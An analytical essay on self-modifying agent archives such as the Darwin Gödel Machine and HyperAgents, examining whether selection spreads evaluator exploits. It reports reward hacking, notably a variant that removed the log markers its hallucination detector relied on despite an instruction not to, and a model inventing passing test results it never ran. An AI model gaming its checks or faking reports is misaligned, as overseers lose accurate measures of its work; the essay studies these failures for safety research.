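# What self-modifying agent archives show about selection and misalignment

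## Agent archives, selection and model organisms

An agent archive is a stored collection of versions of an AI agent or program. A search program picks versions from the archive, has a language model rewrite them, tests the results and stores new versions. Researchers built these systems to produce better software, mostly better coding agents, and succeeded. Some runs also produced versions that scored well by gaming their tests. People who worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose behaviour departs from what its makers wanted, would like to study such behaviour under controlled conditions. Nobody designed these systems to show how it arises, so there is a fair amount of evidence about the outcome and much less about the cause.

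### A coding agent that rewrites itself

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To make it do a job, engineers wrap it in code that passes it the task, runs the commands it outputs and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this code an agent harness, or scaffold, and notes that testing "an agent" means testing the harness and model together.

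*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a coding agent whose harness gives the model two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other views files or overwrites them, replacing the whole file even to change a single line. When the agent is given its own code and a note that the editing tool needs work, it adds a command that replaces one passage of text with another, but makes no change if the original passage occurs more than once in the file. The result is a second agent with the same model and a slightly different harness. It can also take on coding tasks, including rewriting itself again.

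The model is frozen, meaning that its weights (the numbers set by training) do not change during the run. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%, and all the changes that produced this gain were in the harness. Everything that a variant (one version of the agent) passes on to its descendants is therefore in files that a person can read. A variant and its chain of ancestors form a lineage, and lineages accumulate in the archive. Zhang and colleagues store every variant that still runs and can still edit code. In the SWE-bench run, just over half of the new variants met both conditions.

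Other archives work differently. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems, an earlier system, one fixed agent writes all the new agents. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs.

All of them need an evaluator, the tests or scoring code that give each variant its score. Anthropic calls a single piece of scoring logic a grader. In its example, a flight-booking agent may end its session with "Your flight has been booked" even if the airline's database contains no reservation, and a grader that checks only the session log would miss the error. An evaluator exploit is a change that raises the score without the improvement the score is meant to measure. It is also called reward hacking, objective hacking or cheating.

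Agents that rewrite themselves have an additional way to game an evaluation, because their own code may produce part of the evidence that the evaluator reads. One Darwin Gödel Machine variant got a perfect score on a test for faked tool use by removing the markers that the test relied on. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's public account of the work, states that the system "hacked its reward function".

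### Does an archive evolve?

The designers themselves make the comparison with Darwin, and biologists have a standard test for whether it is more than a figure of speech. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary. Lewontin's 1985 rewording, quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, requires variation in traits, some inheritance of that variation, and variants that leave different numbers of offspring. According to this version, any trait that meets all three conditions may be expected to evolve.

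Lewontin says that the inheritance need not be genetic and could be cultural. He also describes a case with no organisms, in which strands of RNA copy themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. When the experimenters added a chemical that hinders copying, the ordinary strand took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Both took 1.0 minute without the chemical, so the mutant's advantage depended entirely on this one feature of its surroundings.

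An archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine type easily meets Lewontin's conditions. Variation comes from the proposal step, in which a language model writes a changed version of a parent. These changes are far from random, because a model first reads the record of the parent's failures and suggests a repair, but the conditions don't require random mutation. Inheritance comes from copying, since the child starts with all of the parent's code and keeps every line that isn't edited. Differences in reproduction come from the rule that picks parents, which favours high scorers. Variants almost never die, because one that enters the archive stays there and keeps some chance of becoming a parent, so selection within the archive acts only through how many children each variant has.

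Scores are noisy, particularly when they are based on only a few dozen tasks. To the extent that a variant's high score reflects luck, choosing it as a parent does not improve its children. The conditions for evolution also apply to each trait separately, so evidence that coding ability evolves in an archive does not show that cheating does. For an exploit to evolve, some variants must carry it and others not, children must inherit it, and carrying it must change how many children a variant gets. An exploit that does not affect the score does not meet the last condition, however many variants contain it.

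In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but think it hard to govern by until somebody attaches measurable thresholds to it. The archives are breeder scenarios because people wrote the evaluator and the rule for choosing parents. If a run favours cheats, the fault lies in a gap between what those people measured and what they wanted. They can change the evaluator or the rule and repeat the whole run, which nobody can do with an ecosystem.

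### Model organisms, deliberate and accidental

In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) proposed deliberately creating misaligned AI models to study, much as medical researchers breed mice to have a disease. They wanted "in vitro demonstrations of the kinds of failures that might pose existential threats", by which they mainly meant deception. A model might perform well in training so that it can pursue a different goal once in use, or it might behave while people are watching closely and seek reward by illegitimate means when they are not. At the time, they saw almost no strong evidence of either. They knew of good examples of reward hacking on obviously flawed reward functions, but treated these as separate from the failures that worried them.

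Researchers build the failure on purpose so that they know it is there. They either put the trait in themselves or include a way to check for it, such as a hidden scratchpad in which the model reasons before it answers. They can then test whether a detection method catches the trait and whether further training removes it. They can also vary the conditions, such as how often training rewarded the wrong behaviour or how much the model knew about its own situation.

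One set-up in the proposal closely resembles what happened in the archives. Researchers train a code-writing model whose reward comes from a function it can redefine, and see whether it learns to do so. In a harder version, they penalise any tampering during training, tell the model that nobody will monitor it after deployment, and observe what it does in a setting labelled as deployment. An archive that produces an exploit provides something like the first half of this experiment, but it lacks the harder version, which would distinguish a crude shortcut from a policy of behaving well only when observed.

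In a deliberate model organism, researchers choose the trait in advance, can reliably tell whether a given system has it, and can compare systems made with and without the suspected cause. In an accidental one, someone notices the trait afterwards, in a run that had another purpose. The Darwin Gödel Machine did have comparison runs, one without self-improvement and one without the archive. Zhang and colleagues designed these runs to explain why coding scores rose, and the runs do that well, but they were not designed to test what caused a trait noticed afterwards.

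Hubinger and colleagues rank demonstrations of misalignment by how much artificial steering they need, from a model that misbehaves because researchers trained or prompted it to, up to one that misbehaves although its developers tried to prevent it. The less steering a demonstration needs, the better it is as evidence of what will happen in ordinary use. Nobody steered the archives towards cheating, and in the case of the markers the instructions forbade the change. This lack of steering is a reason to take these accidents seriously, but it also means we don't know what produced them.

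Whether these agents count as model organisms depends on how strictly one defines the term. In the comments under *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, one reader wanted to reserve it for catastrophic failures, while another wanted to include milder ones, such as work that looks good to an overseer but isn't. A coding agent that tampers with its own log could count only under the broader definition.

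### Appeared, kept, spread

It takes separate evidence to show that an exploit appeared, that the archive kept it, and that it spread because it raised the score. People who describe these episodes tend to conflate these three claims.

Showing that an exploit appeared requires one variant, the edit that produced it, and a check that the score rose without the improvement it was meant to measure. This is the easiest of the claims to establish, and the evidence is often very good because archives store every change.

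Showing that a change was kept requires a later variant that still contains it. This is weak evidence that selection favored the change if the archive stores nearly every variant that runs. Even a change that survives in the best agent's ancestry may not have helped, because a single round of rewriting can contain both a useful edit and a harmful one, and the agent's descendants copy both. If the useful edit is the reason the lineage has descendants, the harmful edit spreads with it.

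Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, had a language model search the released records of several such systems for edits that compromise how a system runs, scores or records its variants. It flagged some in every system, and in the two longest-running ones a number of early edits were still present in the final best agent. By design, the labels don't cover the editing model's intent or whether the change benefited the variant, so the audit can show that these edits appeared and were kept, but not that they spread because they raised the score.

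Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks miss properties such as safety, the self-modification loop "could amplify misalignment over successive generations". Amplification means that a misaligned trait becomes more common than it would have without selection on scores. Testing for it requires a neutral control, a run in which parents are chosen without regard to their scores.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set twenty agents to do long arithmetic for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same frozen model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each task. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, and a language model wrote their prompts by rewriting those of the most profitable survivors. One market fined wrong answers, while the other charged for every token of output (a token is a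 word or piece of a word), regardless of correctness. In the neutral control, two randomly chosen agents left each round, and offspring of randomly chosen parents replaced them. Each version ran ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round |
|---|---|---|
| Market that fines wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Market that charges for output | 37% | 10% |
| Neutral control | 38% | 67% |

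The neutral runs in the bottom row suggest that about half of the rise to 94% might have come from proposal bias rather than selection. Proposal bias is the language model's tendency to write a trait into new variants whatever the selection favours. Ten neutral runs were too few, though, to establish that the upward drift was real. The collapse to 10% is much more convincing as a selection effect, meaning the part of a trait's spread that is due to its carriers leaving more descendants, because it went against the drift. Also, in eight of the ten runs of the market where the collapse occurred, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs.

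That market, however, paid the same for any answer, right or wrong, so inaccuracy brought no advantage of its own. It spread because brevity was profitable, and this model gets long sums wrong when it does not write out its working. Biologists call traits linked in this way correlated traits. An exploit in an archive could spread in the same way, alongside whatever raises the score, and a record of rising scores and multiplying descendants would look much the same.

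None of this requires an intention to cheat. Pilgrim and colleagues never told the agents, or the model that rewrote the prompts, what the market paid for, and gave them no feedback, so they could not have gamed the payoffs deliberately. The later prompts simply contained lines like "You are a silent calculator". The self-rewriting agents are a less clear case, because a model reads test results and proposes changes based on them, so deliberate gaming remains possible. But an exploit can arise without it, and is poor evidence of a lasting disposition to deceive. The model's weights don't change. A lineage inherits code and instructions, and a bad edit can persist for dozens of generations even if the model that wrote it would never write it again. A harness can still contain an instruction that makes the agent as a whole misbehave on every task, and swapping in a better-behaved model would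 not delete that instruction.

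## How the systems propose, score and keep variants

How long a bad edit lasts depends on a search program's rules for copying and keeping variants, which differ between systems. Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS) uses one fixed agent to write all the others. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), each agent rewrites its own code. HyperAgents, an extension of the DGM, also lets an agent rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself. AlphaEvolve instead evolves programs that solve a stated problem, such as multiplying matrices in fewer steps. These programs are not agents and take no part in writing their successors.

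### ADAS: one designer that reads the whole archive

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, used GPT-4 as a "meta agent", an agent that designs other agents. GPT-4 writes each new agent as one Python function that takes in a task and returns an answer. All the agents share the rest of the harness, which is fewer than 100 lines of code for things like querying a model. During tests, the agents run on the cheaper GPT-3.5.

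The archive starts with hand-designed agents, such as one that tells the model to reason before it answers. In each round, the meta agent receives the archive with its scores and an instruction to maximise performance by proposing "interestingly new" agents. It describes an idea, writes the code, and reviews its own work twice for novelty and mistakes. The search program then runs the new agent on a set of validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent has up to five attempts to repair it. The new agent then enters the archive with its score, even if the score is poor.

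The search on ARC, a set of logic puzzles, ran for 25 rounds and tested each agent on only 20 validation questions, each answered five times to reduce noise. Separate 30-round searches covered reading comprehension, mathematics, general knowledge and science. The best agent from the mathematics search scored 53.4% on test questions not used in the search, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-designed agent.

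ADAS puts its whole archive into the model's context, and the program does not pick a parent. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, a 2025 paper on searches of this type, describes a more general loop in which a function chooses part of the archive to include. In ADAS, a new agent inherits whatever the meta agent decides to reuse, possibly from several earlier agents. The best ARC agent combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had led to a high score at first. Hu and colleagues compare this to crossover, the mixing of genes from two parents.

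This makes selection effects hard to detect in ADAS. Scores influence later agents only because the meta agent reads them. If a trait recurs, the archive alone cannot show whether GPT-4 copied it because agents with it had scored well or simply tends to write agents that way.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine: agents that edit themselves

The DGM takes its name from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Zhang and colleagues considered such proofs impossible in practice, so their system makes the change and then tests it. A run starts with a single coding agent, and each round has four steps:

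1. The search program picks a parent from the archive.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the record of a task that it failed, and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes that improvement to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The search program tests the child, and stores it if it runs and can still edit code.

The record given to o1 includes the hidden tests for the failed task, which the agent has no access to while it is being scored. This makes cheating possible, since a proposal could build the answers into the agent's code. The prompt instructs o1 to suggest only improvements that would help with any project. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the risk and report that they checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of answers tailored to particular tests.

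A child can later edit any of the code it inherits, including the prompts, the tools and the order of work, but it cannot edit the rule for choosing parents, the code that maintains the archive or the prompt that o1 receives. A better agent may therefore carry out o1's proposals more skilfully, but it cannot change how o1 arrives at them.

Testing is expensive, so it happens in stages. Each new agent first attempts 10 SWE-bench tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140, for 200 in all. The first 60 tasks come from just two software projects, Django and Sphinx, so most variants are scored on a rather narrow sample of programming work.

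### The odds of becoming a parent

In the SWE-bench run, 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code and so stayed in the archive whatever their scores, which left the choice of parents as the only point where selection could act among them. Zhang and colleagues give each agent a weight w, and the agent's chance of being picked in any one draw is its weight divided by the total for the archive:

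w = s × h

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(α − α₀)))

h = 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks that the agent solved, and n is the number of its children that can edit code. The constant λ = 10 sets how sharply the weight rises with the score, and α₀ = 0.5 is the score at which s reaches one half. Agents with a perfect score are not eligible. The program draws two parents at a time for SWE-bench and four for Polyglot, a second coding benchmark, and it can draw the same agent more than once.

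For an agent that scores 50%, the exponent is zero and s is 0.5. For one that scores 20%, s is 1 / (1 + e³), or about 0.047. Four working children reduce either weight to a fifth. The last column below gives each agent's chance in an archive that contained only these four:

| Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.500 | 76% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 15% |
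| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 7% |
| 20% | 4 | 0.009 | 1% |

An agent that scores 50% is about 10.5 times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 20% if both have the same number of children. If the weaker agent has no children, the ratio falls to 2.1 when the stronger one has four, and the weaker one is more likely to be chosen once the stronger one has ten. Only working children count, so a high-scoring agent whose children are mostly broken keeps its high weight.

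Weak agents can also account for most draws if there are enough of them. If an archive holds one agent that scores 50% and thirty that score 20%, all without children, the strong agent has only a 26% chance of being picked in each draw.

The same formula shows how much an agent could gain by exploiting the evaluator. An exploit that raises an agent's score from 20% to 22%, or one more task out of 50, increases its weight by 21%. Luck can easily have a larger effect. An agent that would solve 20% of such tasks in the long run will typically score about five percentage points above or below that on a sample of 60, and scoring five points higher raises its weight by 60%. There are also only about two births for each agent in the final archive, so a single run could hardly reveal an advantage as small as 21%. An exploit that raised the score from 20% to 50% would increase the weight far more,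 and its effect would be easier to detect.

A change that lowers the score can also survive in the winning lineage. The best SWE-bench agent descends from variants, created in rounds 4 and 56, that each scored lower than their parents. Zhang and colleagues present this as a strength of the archive, because a lower-scoring variant can still lead to a better one.

### What the DGM runs achieved

The DGM raised the score on SWE-bench from 20.0% to 50.0%, and on the full Polyglot benchmark, which consists of programming exercises in six languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the score rose more, from 14.0% to 38.0%.

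Zhang and colleagues report one full DGM run on SWE-bench, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. They ran the system three times on Polyglot, where testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $5, compared with $350 for SWE-bench. The best agents from the three runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. These runs provide some evidence that the size of the gain is repeatable, but much less about whether any particular edit would turn up again.

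These scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of the benchmark that people had checked for solvable tasks, which has since lost its value as a test. According to Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. The archive is still useful for studying how edits spread, because the scores determined each agent's odds of becoming a parent whether or not they measured coding skill well.

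### AlphaEvolve: programs that solve a problem

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaEvolve, a system for problems whose solutions a computer can grade. The user writes the evaluator, a function that returns one or more numbers for AlphaEvolve to maximise. If the aim is to find the largest possible graph with some property, the evaluator runs the evolved code to get a graph, checks that the graph has the property, and returns its size. The user also supplies a starting program and marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change.

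In each round, AlphaEvolve's program database supplies a parent program and some other programs as inspiration. The prompt shows their code and usually their scores and output. Two Google models write the changes. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the faster one, Gemini Flash, as providing breadth and the more capable one, Gemini Pro, as providing depth. The models normally return a list of passages to replace. AlphaEvolve applies the replacements and runs the evaluator, which can test in stages, reserving harder tests for programs that pass the easier ones.

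*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a 2025 account by users of AlphaEvolve, calls this a loop that "mimics natural selection", in which the model mutates some of the better-performing programs. The database borrows from two established methods. One, MAP-Elites, groups programs by features such as length or complexity and keeps the best in each group. The other divides the population into separate "islands" so that one early success does not take over the whole population.

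Descriptions of what the database keeps differ slightly. In Novikov and colleagues' pseudocode, every new program is added with its results, but their text describes storing promising ones. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) states that only top-ranked, correct programs go back into the database. By that description, the system selects both when it stores programs and when it draws parents, and a weak variant leaves no descendants, whereas in the DGM it always has some chance of leaving some.

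Novikov and colleagues report that a search typically takes thousands of model samples. The code behind their faster methods of matrix multiplication developed through 15 mutations. One of those methods multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method of this type needed 49. They also tried more than 50 open mathematical problems, matching the best known result on about 75% of them and beating it on about 20%.

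In AlphaEvolve, a program that gets better at multiplying matrices does not get better at writing programs. The models that propose changes stay the same, although the instructions in their prompts can optionally be evolved too. In the DGM, by contrast, a change that improves an agent's coding may also improve how it builds its children. AlphaEvolve has no evolved agent that could acquire a habit of gaming tests, so an exploit there is evidence about the evaluator and the models that wrote code for it.

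Each user also has to build their own evaluator. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* explains that the commercial service supplies the models, database and prompts but leaves the evaluator to customers. This can be hard work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Users have reported evaluator exploits during this process.

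### HyperAgents: an editable improvement procedure

The DGM's prompt for telling o1 how to diagnose a parent is fixed and specific to coding. The DGM also relies on an overlap between its task and self-modification, since an agent that is better at coding should be better at rewriting its own code. An agent that became better at writing poetry would not gain this advantage. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to remove both limits. Jenny Zhang led this project and the DGM.

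A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work that the evaluator scores, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. The meta agent starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. It also receives the location of earlier evaluation results and the number of rounds left. No separate model diagnoses failures, so the meta agent has to work out what went wrong and what to change.

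The November 2026 version of the paper covers four kinds of task: coding, predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, writing reward functions to train a simulated robot, and grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the changes for coding, to match the DGM, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet writes them for the other three. On the same 50 Polyglot tasks, the median score rose from 14.0% to 34.0%, a similar gain to the DGM's.

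The rule for choosing parents is almost the same as in the DGM, but the midpoint is the average of the three best scores in the archive at the time, instead of a constant 0.5. This keeps selection strong as the archive improves. With the DGM's constant, an agent that scores 90% has only 3% more weight than one that scores 80%. With a midpoint of 85%, it has 65% more weight.

In the main experiments, a hyperagent can change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and number of model calls. It cannot change the evaluator, the task data, the language model, the number of rounds or the parent-selection rule. Zhang and colleagues keep these fixed for safety, to stop hyperagents from gaming the evaluation, and to make runs comparable.

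Hyperagents made useful changes to the editable procedure, adding tools to track scores across generations and files to store lessons from earlier attempts. In one stored note, a hyperagent described one version of the paper reviewer as the most accurate but "too harsh", and proposed combining it with a more balanced version. Variants can inherit this written advice along with working code.

To find out whether such changes helped in general, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and had them produce mathematics graders for 50 rounds. They ran each condition five times, with the meta agent held fixed:

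| Part carried over | Median gain in test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 points |
| Task agent only | 10 points |
| Meta agent only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

Nearly all the benefit came from the evolved meta agent. The starting grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain may come from a fairly simple repair, but the original meta agent had the same 50 rounds and mostly failed to make that repair.

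Edits to the meta agent make it harder to trace how traits spread, because they do not change a variant's own task score and so do not directly improve its chance of becoming a parent. Such an edit gains an advantage only if descendants that inherit it score well. A harmful edit to the improvement procedure could likewise spread for several generations before it affected scores.

The safety section of *Hyperagents* reports that all code the agents wrote ran in isolated containers with limits on time, memory and computing power, and with no general access to outside networks. People oversaw the experiments, and the released logs include prompts, tool calls, code changes and failures. The agents had no access to the final test tasks, which Zhang and colleagues say prevents direct leakage but "does not eliminate gaming of the training proxy". They discuss such gaming as a risk but describe no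 case of it. They also warn that such systems could come to change faster than people can audit them, which may make the present safeguards impractical.

### Where selection enters

| | ADAS | DGM | AlphaEvolve | HyperAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What evolves | Agents | Coding agents | Programs that solve a problem | Agents and their improvement procedure |
| What a variant inherits | Whatever the meta agent reuses | All of the parent's code | The parent program | All of the parent's code, including the meta agent |
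| What writes the change | GPT-4 | The parent, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following a proposal from o1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | The parent, on Claude 4.5 Sonnet (3.5 for coding) |
| What the writer sees | The whole archive, with scores | o1: the parent's code and a failed task with its hidden tests. The parent: o1's proposal | The parent, other programs and their scores | Its own code and earlier evaluation results |
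| Source of the score | Validation questions | 10, 60 or 200 SWE-bench tasks; up to 60 on Polyglot | The user's evaluator | Training or validation tasks |
| What stays in the archive | Every finished agent | Every agent that can edit code | Promising programs, by most descriptions | Every agent that runs |
| What a variant can edit | Nothing | Its own code | Nothing | Its own code, including the meta agent |
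| Length of a run | 25 or 30 rounds | 80 rounds | Thousands of model samples | 80, 100 or 200 rounds in the main runs |
| Number of runs | Separate searches on five task sets | One on SWE-bench, three on Polyglot | Searches on over 50 mathematical problems, plus engineering tasks | Five per method |

These differences affect how easily a researcher could run a neutral control. ADAS has no parent-selection rule to replace with random choice, and in AlphaEvolve a researcher might have to change both what the database stores and how it draws parents. In the DGM and HyperAgents, a neutral control requires changing only one function. Zhang and colleagues did this in a side experiment with HyperAgents to find out whether agents could design a better selection rule themselves.

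One experiment compared three versions on paper review and robotics, with five runs of each. The first chose parents at random throughout. The second started with random choice but let the newest agent's code select the next parents. The third used the usual handwritten rule. The average score on the test tasks started at 0.030 and rose to 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the self-written rules and 0.532 with the handwritten rule. The differences between the versions were not statistically significant.

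In every run that allowed agents to replace random choice, they soon switched to variants of a standard formula that favours options with high scores or few previous trials. An agent could in principle have written a rule that favoured its own descendants, giving it control over its own reproduction, but the paper describes no such case.

The random runs achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that the handwritten rule did. Much of the improvement in these archives may therefore come from the language model's proposals. Parent selection may add a smaller amount, which five runs were too few to measure reliably. The comparison is not perfectly neutral, because each run's final figure comes from an agent picked for its validation or training score. It also covers only task performance, and nobody has reported how often exploits appeared under each rule.

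## The Darwin Gödel Machine variant that removed its hallucination markers

The best-documented exploit in these archives comes from a separate DGM run. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that the model behind their coding agents sometimes hallucinated tool use, reporting that it had used tools when it had not. They wanted to see whether the DGM could evolve agents that didn't do this. One variant, node 114, got a perfect score without fixing the problem. The paper prints the edit responsible, which shows what changed but not why.

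### The invented test results

The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. During a long task, its context fills up with earlier commands and their results. Zhang and colleagues found that when the context was very long, Claude tended to write out a command and its result as ordinary text, without asking the harness to run the command.

The example comes from a task in Django, a Python web framework. Claude said it would run a set of database tests and wrote the command, but no test ran. Claude then wrote a full report in which six tests passed in 0.001 seconds. It described what each test had verified, explained the speed by saying that the tests only simulated the database program, and concluded that the bug was fixed.

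Sakana AI's public account misleadingly lists this faked report among the instances in which the DGM hacked its reward function. The paper treats the habit as Claude's own, and it was the reason for starting the hallucination run, so selection in that run cannot have produced it. Faking a report also gained the agent nothing in the coding runs, because SWE-bench runs its own tests on the finished code and a false entry in the agent's log doesn't affect them. If anything, it hurt the agent, because the false report became part of Claude's context and, as Sakana AI describes, the agent later assumed its changes had passed.

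Evolution might still have affected how often the model hallucinated, because some evolved harnesses feed earlier attempts into later ones, which makes the context longer. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often it happened. The exploit came later, when they scored the DGM on avoiding hallucinations.

### How the markers produced a score

The hallucination run lasted 150 rounds and tested each variant on only three SWE-bench tasks. Zhang and colleagues considered three enough, because an agent that invents tool use on one task will probably do so on others. They kept the settings of the main experiments except for the number of tasks and the scoring.

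Each variant was scored on three tasks, with up to two points per task, and its final score was the average. It earned the first point if its logs showed no invented tool use, and only then could it earn the second, for using tools in every call to Claude. The second point presumably exists because an agent could otherwise avoid inventing tool use by not using tools at all.

To detect inventions, Zhang and colleagues relied on special markers:

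1. When a tool really runs, the harness records its name, input and result in the log, and labels each with a marker.
2. The log becomes part of Claude's context.
3. If Claude invents a tool call, it tends to imitate the real ones, including their markers.
4. The detector searches Claude's own text for markers. Only the harness should write them, so a marker in Claude's text indicates an invented call.

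In the Django example, Claude's invented report imitates the four markers in the agent's code. Its labels, "Tool Used", "Tool Input", "Tool Result" and "Tool Response", match the markers' names.

The detector therefore catches an invented call only if Claude copies the markers into it. If the harness stops writing the markers, Claude has no examples to copy, and the detector misses invented calls in other formats. A variant that removes the markers can get the first point on every task, however much Claude makes up.

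Node 114's second point is harder to explain. If the scoring code had checked the log for markers as proof that tools ran, the variant should have lost that point by removing them. Perhaps the code used some other record of tool calls, and node 114 did use tools every time. Or perhaps the code treated a log without markers as free of problems. The guide to Zhang and colleagues' released code doesn't settle this, because it lists scoring programs for SWE-bench and Polyglot but none for hallucination.

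### Nodes 96 and 114

Node 96 had the second-highest score in the run, 1.67. Its ancestors first improved the logging of tool calls to make invented ones easier to detect, then tried several ways to handle them. One was to delete a supposed tool call from Claude's output if the harness could tell that the tool had not run.

This doesn't stop Claude from making things up, and no change to the harness can do that directly. Deleting the text removes exactly what the detector searches for, but it also removes the false report from what Claude sees, so the report can no longer mislead the agent in later turns. Zhang and colleagues count node 96 as a partial solution with no objective hacking, which seems fair.

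A score of 1.67 is five points averaged over three tasks. If each point is all or nothing, node 96 must have earned full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. It would then have had a clean log on all three tasks and lost a point because Claude answered at least once without using a tool. The partial fix would have scored one point less in total than the exploit.

Node 114 scored 2.0 and was two modifications from the initial agent. The second modification changed how the harness kept its log. Previously, the harness wrote three entries for each tool call, labelled with the markers for the tool, its input and its result, and used a fourth marker for Claude's reply. The edit replaced the first three entries with a single "tool_invocation" record, which has fields for the tool's name, input and result. It put the reply in a similar record named "tool_response". The new code includes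 the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers".

So the log kept all its information about each call and lost only the labels that the detector needed. Zhang and colleagues had told the agent not to change the markers, and had hidden the checking functions from it while it modified itself. But the code that wrote the markers was in the agent's main file, which the agent could edit, so only the instruction protected that code.

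According to Zhang and colleagues, node 114 did not solve the underlying problem. They don't report how many invented calls remained, or how that number compares with its parent's. The edit could have helped a little by accident, because Claude's invented calls imitated the plain-text labels in its context and the new format removed those labels. A detector independent of the agent's own log, such as a record of tool calls kept outside the agent's code, could have measured any such effect.

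### When the agent can see the checking code

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions because they found that objective hacking occurs "more frequently" when the functions are not hidden. They do not report the rate for either condition, how many runs they compared, or what the other exploits were, so the difference could be small or large.

Sakana AI also writes that the DGM removed the markers "in some cases", so there were evidently more than the one the paper documents, node 114.

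If the comparison is sound, it is the paper's most informative evidence about what causes exploits. The rule for choosing parents is the same whether or not the agent can see the checking code, so visibility must first affect the edits that the models propose. The information a model has about its test would then affect how often exploits appear, though selection might multiply them once they exist.

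This still doesn't show that the models intended to cheat. A model that can read the checking code may adapt the agent to it in good faith, much as a programmer changes a file format after reading the program that loads it. The models may also have been able to edit the functions they could see, in which case an honest mistake could have raised the score in more ways.

The agent in node 114's run still had clues about the hidden functions. The instruction to leave certain markers alone was a strong hint that something depended on them. The evaluation logs also provided feedback, which Zhang and colleagues credit with helping the DGM find better ways to detect hallucinations.

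### Gaming, tidying up or luck

The edit could have been a deliberate attempt to defeat the detector, since it did what the instruction had forbidden and led to a perfect score. The comment about text markers also makes it hard to believe that the change was accidental, but the model may have replaced the markers deliberately without knowing that a hidden function would then stop working.

The edit could equally have been a tidy-up. Grouping a call's name, input and result into one record is good practice, and logging is a natural thing to change in a run about false tool reports. Node 96's ancestors changed it too. A tidy-up would also explain why the edit kept all the information, but a deliberate cheat didn't need to discard any. The comment is weak evidence for either explanation, since a model would probably describe the change as a new format in both cases.

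Carelessness might explain why the model ignored the instruction, but wanting to tidy the code does not. The paper doesn't print the instruction's exact wording, which could matter. In the printed lines, the edit stops using the markers but does not alter their definitions. A model told not to *change* the markers might have taken that very literally and thought this edit was allowed.

It is also unclear which model's intention would count, since o1 proposes each change and Claude implements it. Claude may simply have followed a proposal to remove the markers, or it may have decided to remove them while implementing a proposal for better logging. The instruction may have reached both models or only one.

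Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know the variant's motive. They call the case objective hacking, and elsewhere in the paper they report no evidence of malicious behaviour in the agents. They connect the case to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law applies equally to a blind search, which has no intentions.

The most direct evidence about motive would be o1's proposal for node 114 and Claude's output as it made the edit. The paper includes neither, but Zhang and colleagues link to a collection that they say contains all the model output logs from its experiments. A mention of the detector or the score in the proposal would support deliberate gaming, while a request for logs that were easier to process would support a tidy-up. Gaming would still be possible if the detector went unmentioned, because a model's output need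 not include its reasons.

Researchers could also repeat the step. They could return to node 114's parent, have o1 and Claude produce the next version a hundred times, and count how often the markers disappear. The results would vary, because the DGM runs its models at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that leaves a good deal of randomness in their output. The useful comparison is between prompts:

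| Change to the prompt | Result expected from gaming | Result expected from tidying up |
|---|---|---|
| State that the markers affect the score | More removals | No more removals than before, perhaps fewer |
| Describe the markers as ordinary log labels, with no bearing on the score | Fewer removals | About as many removals |
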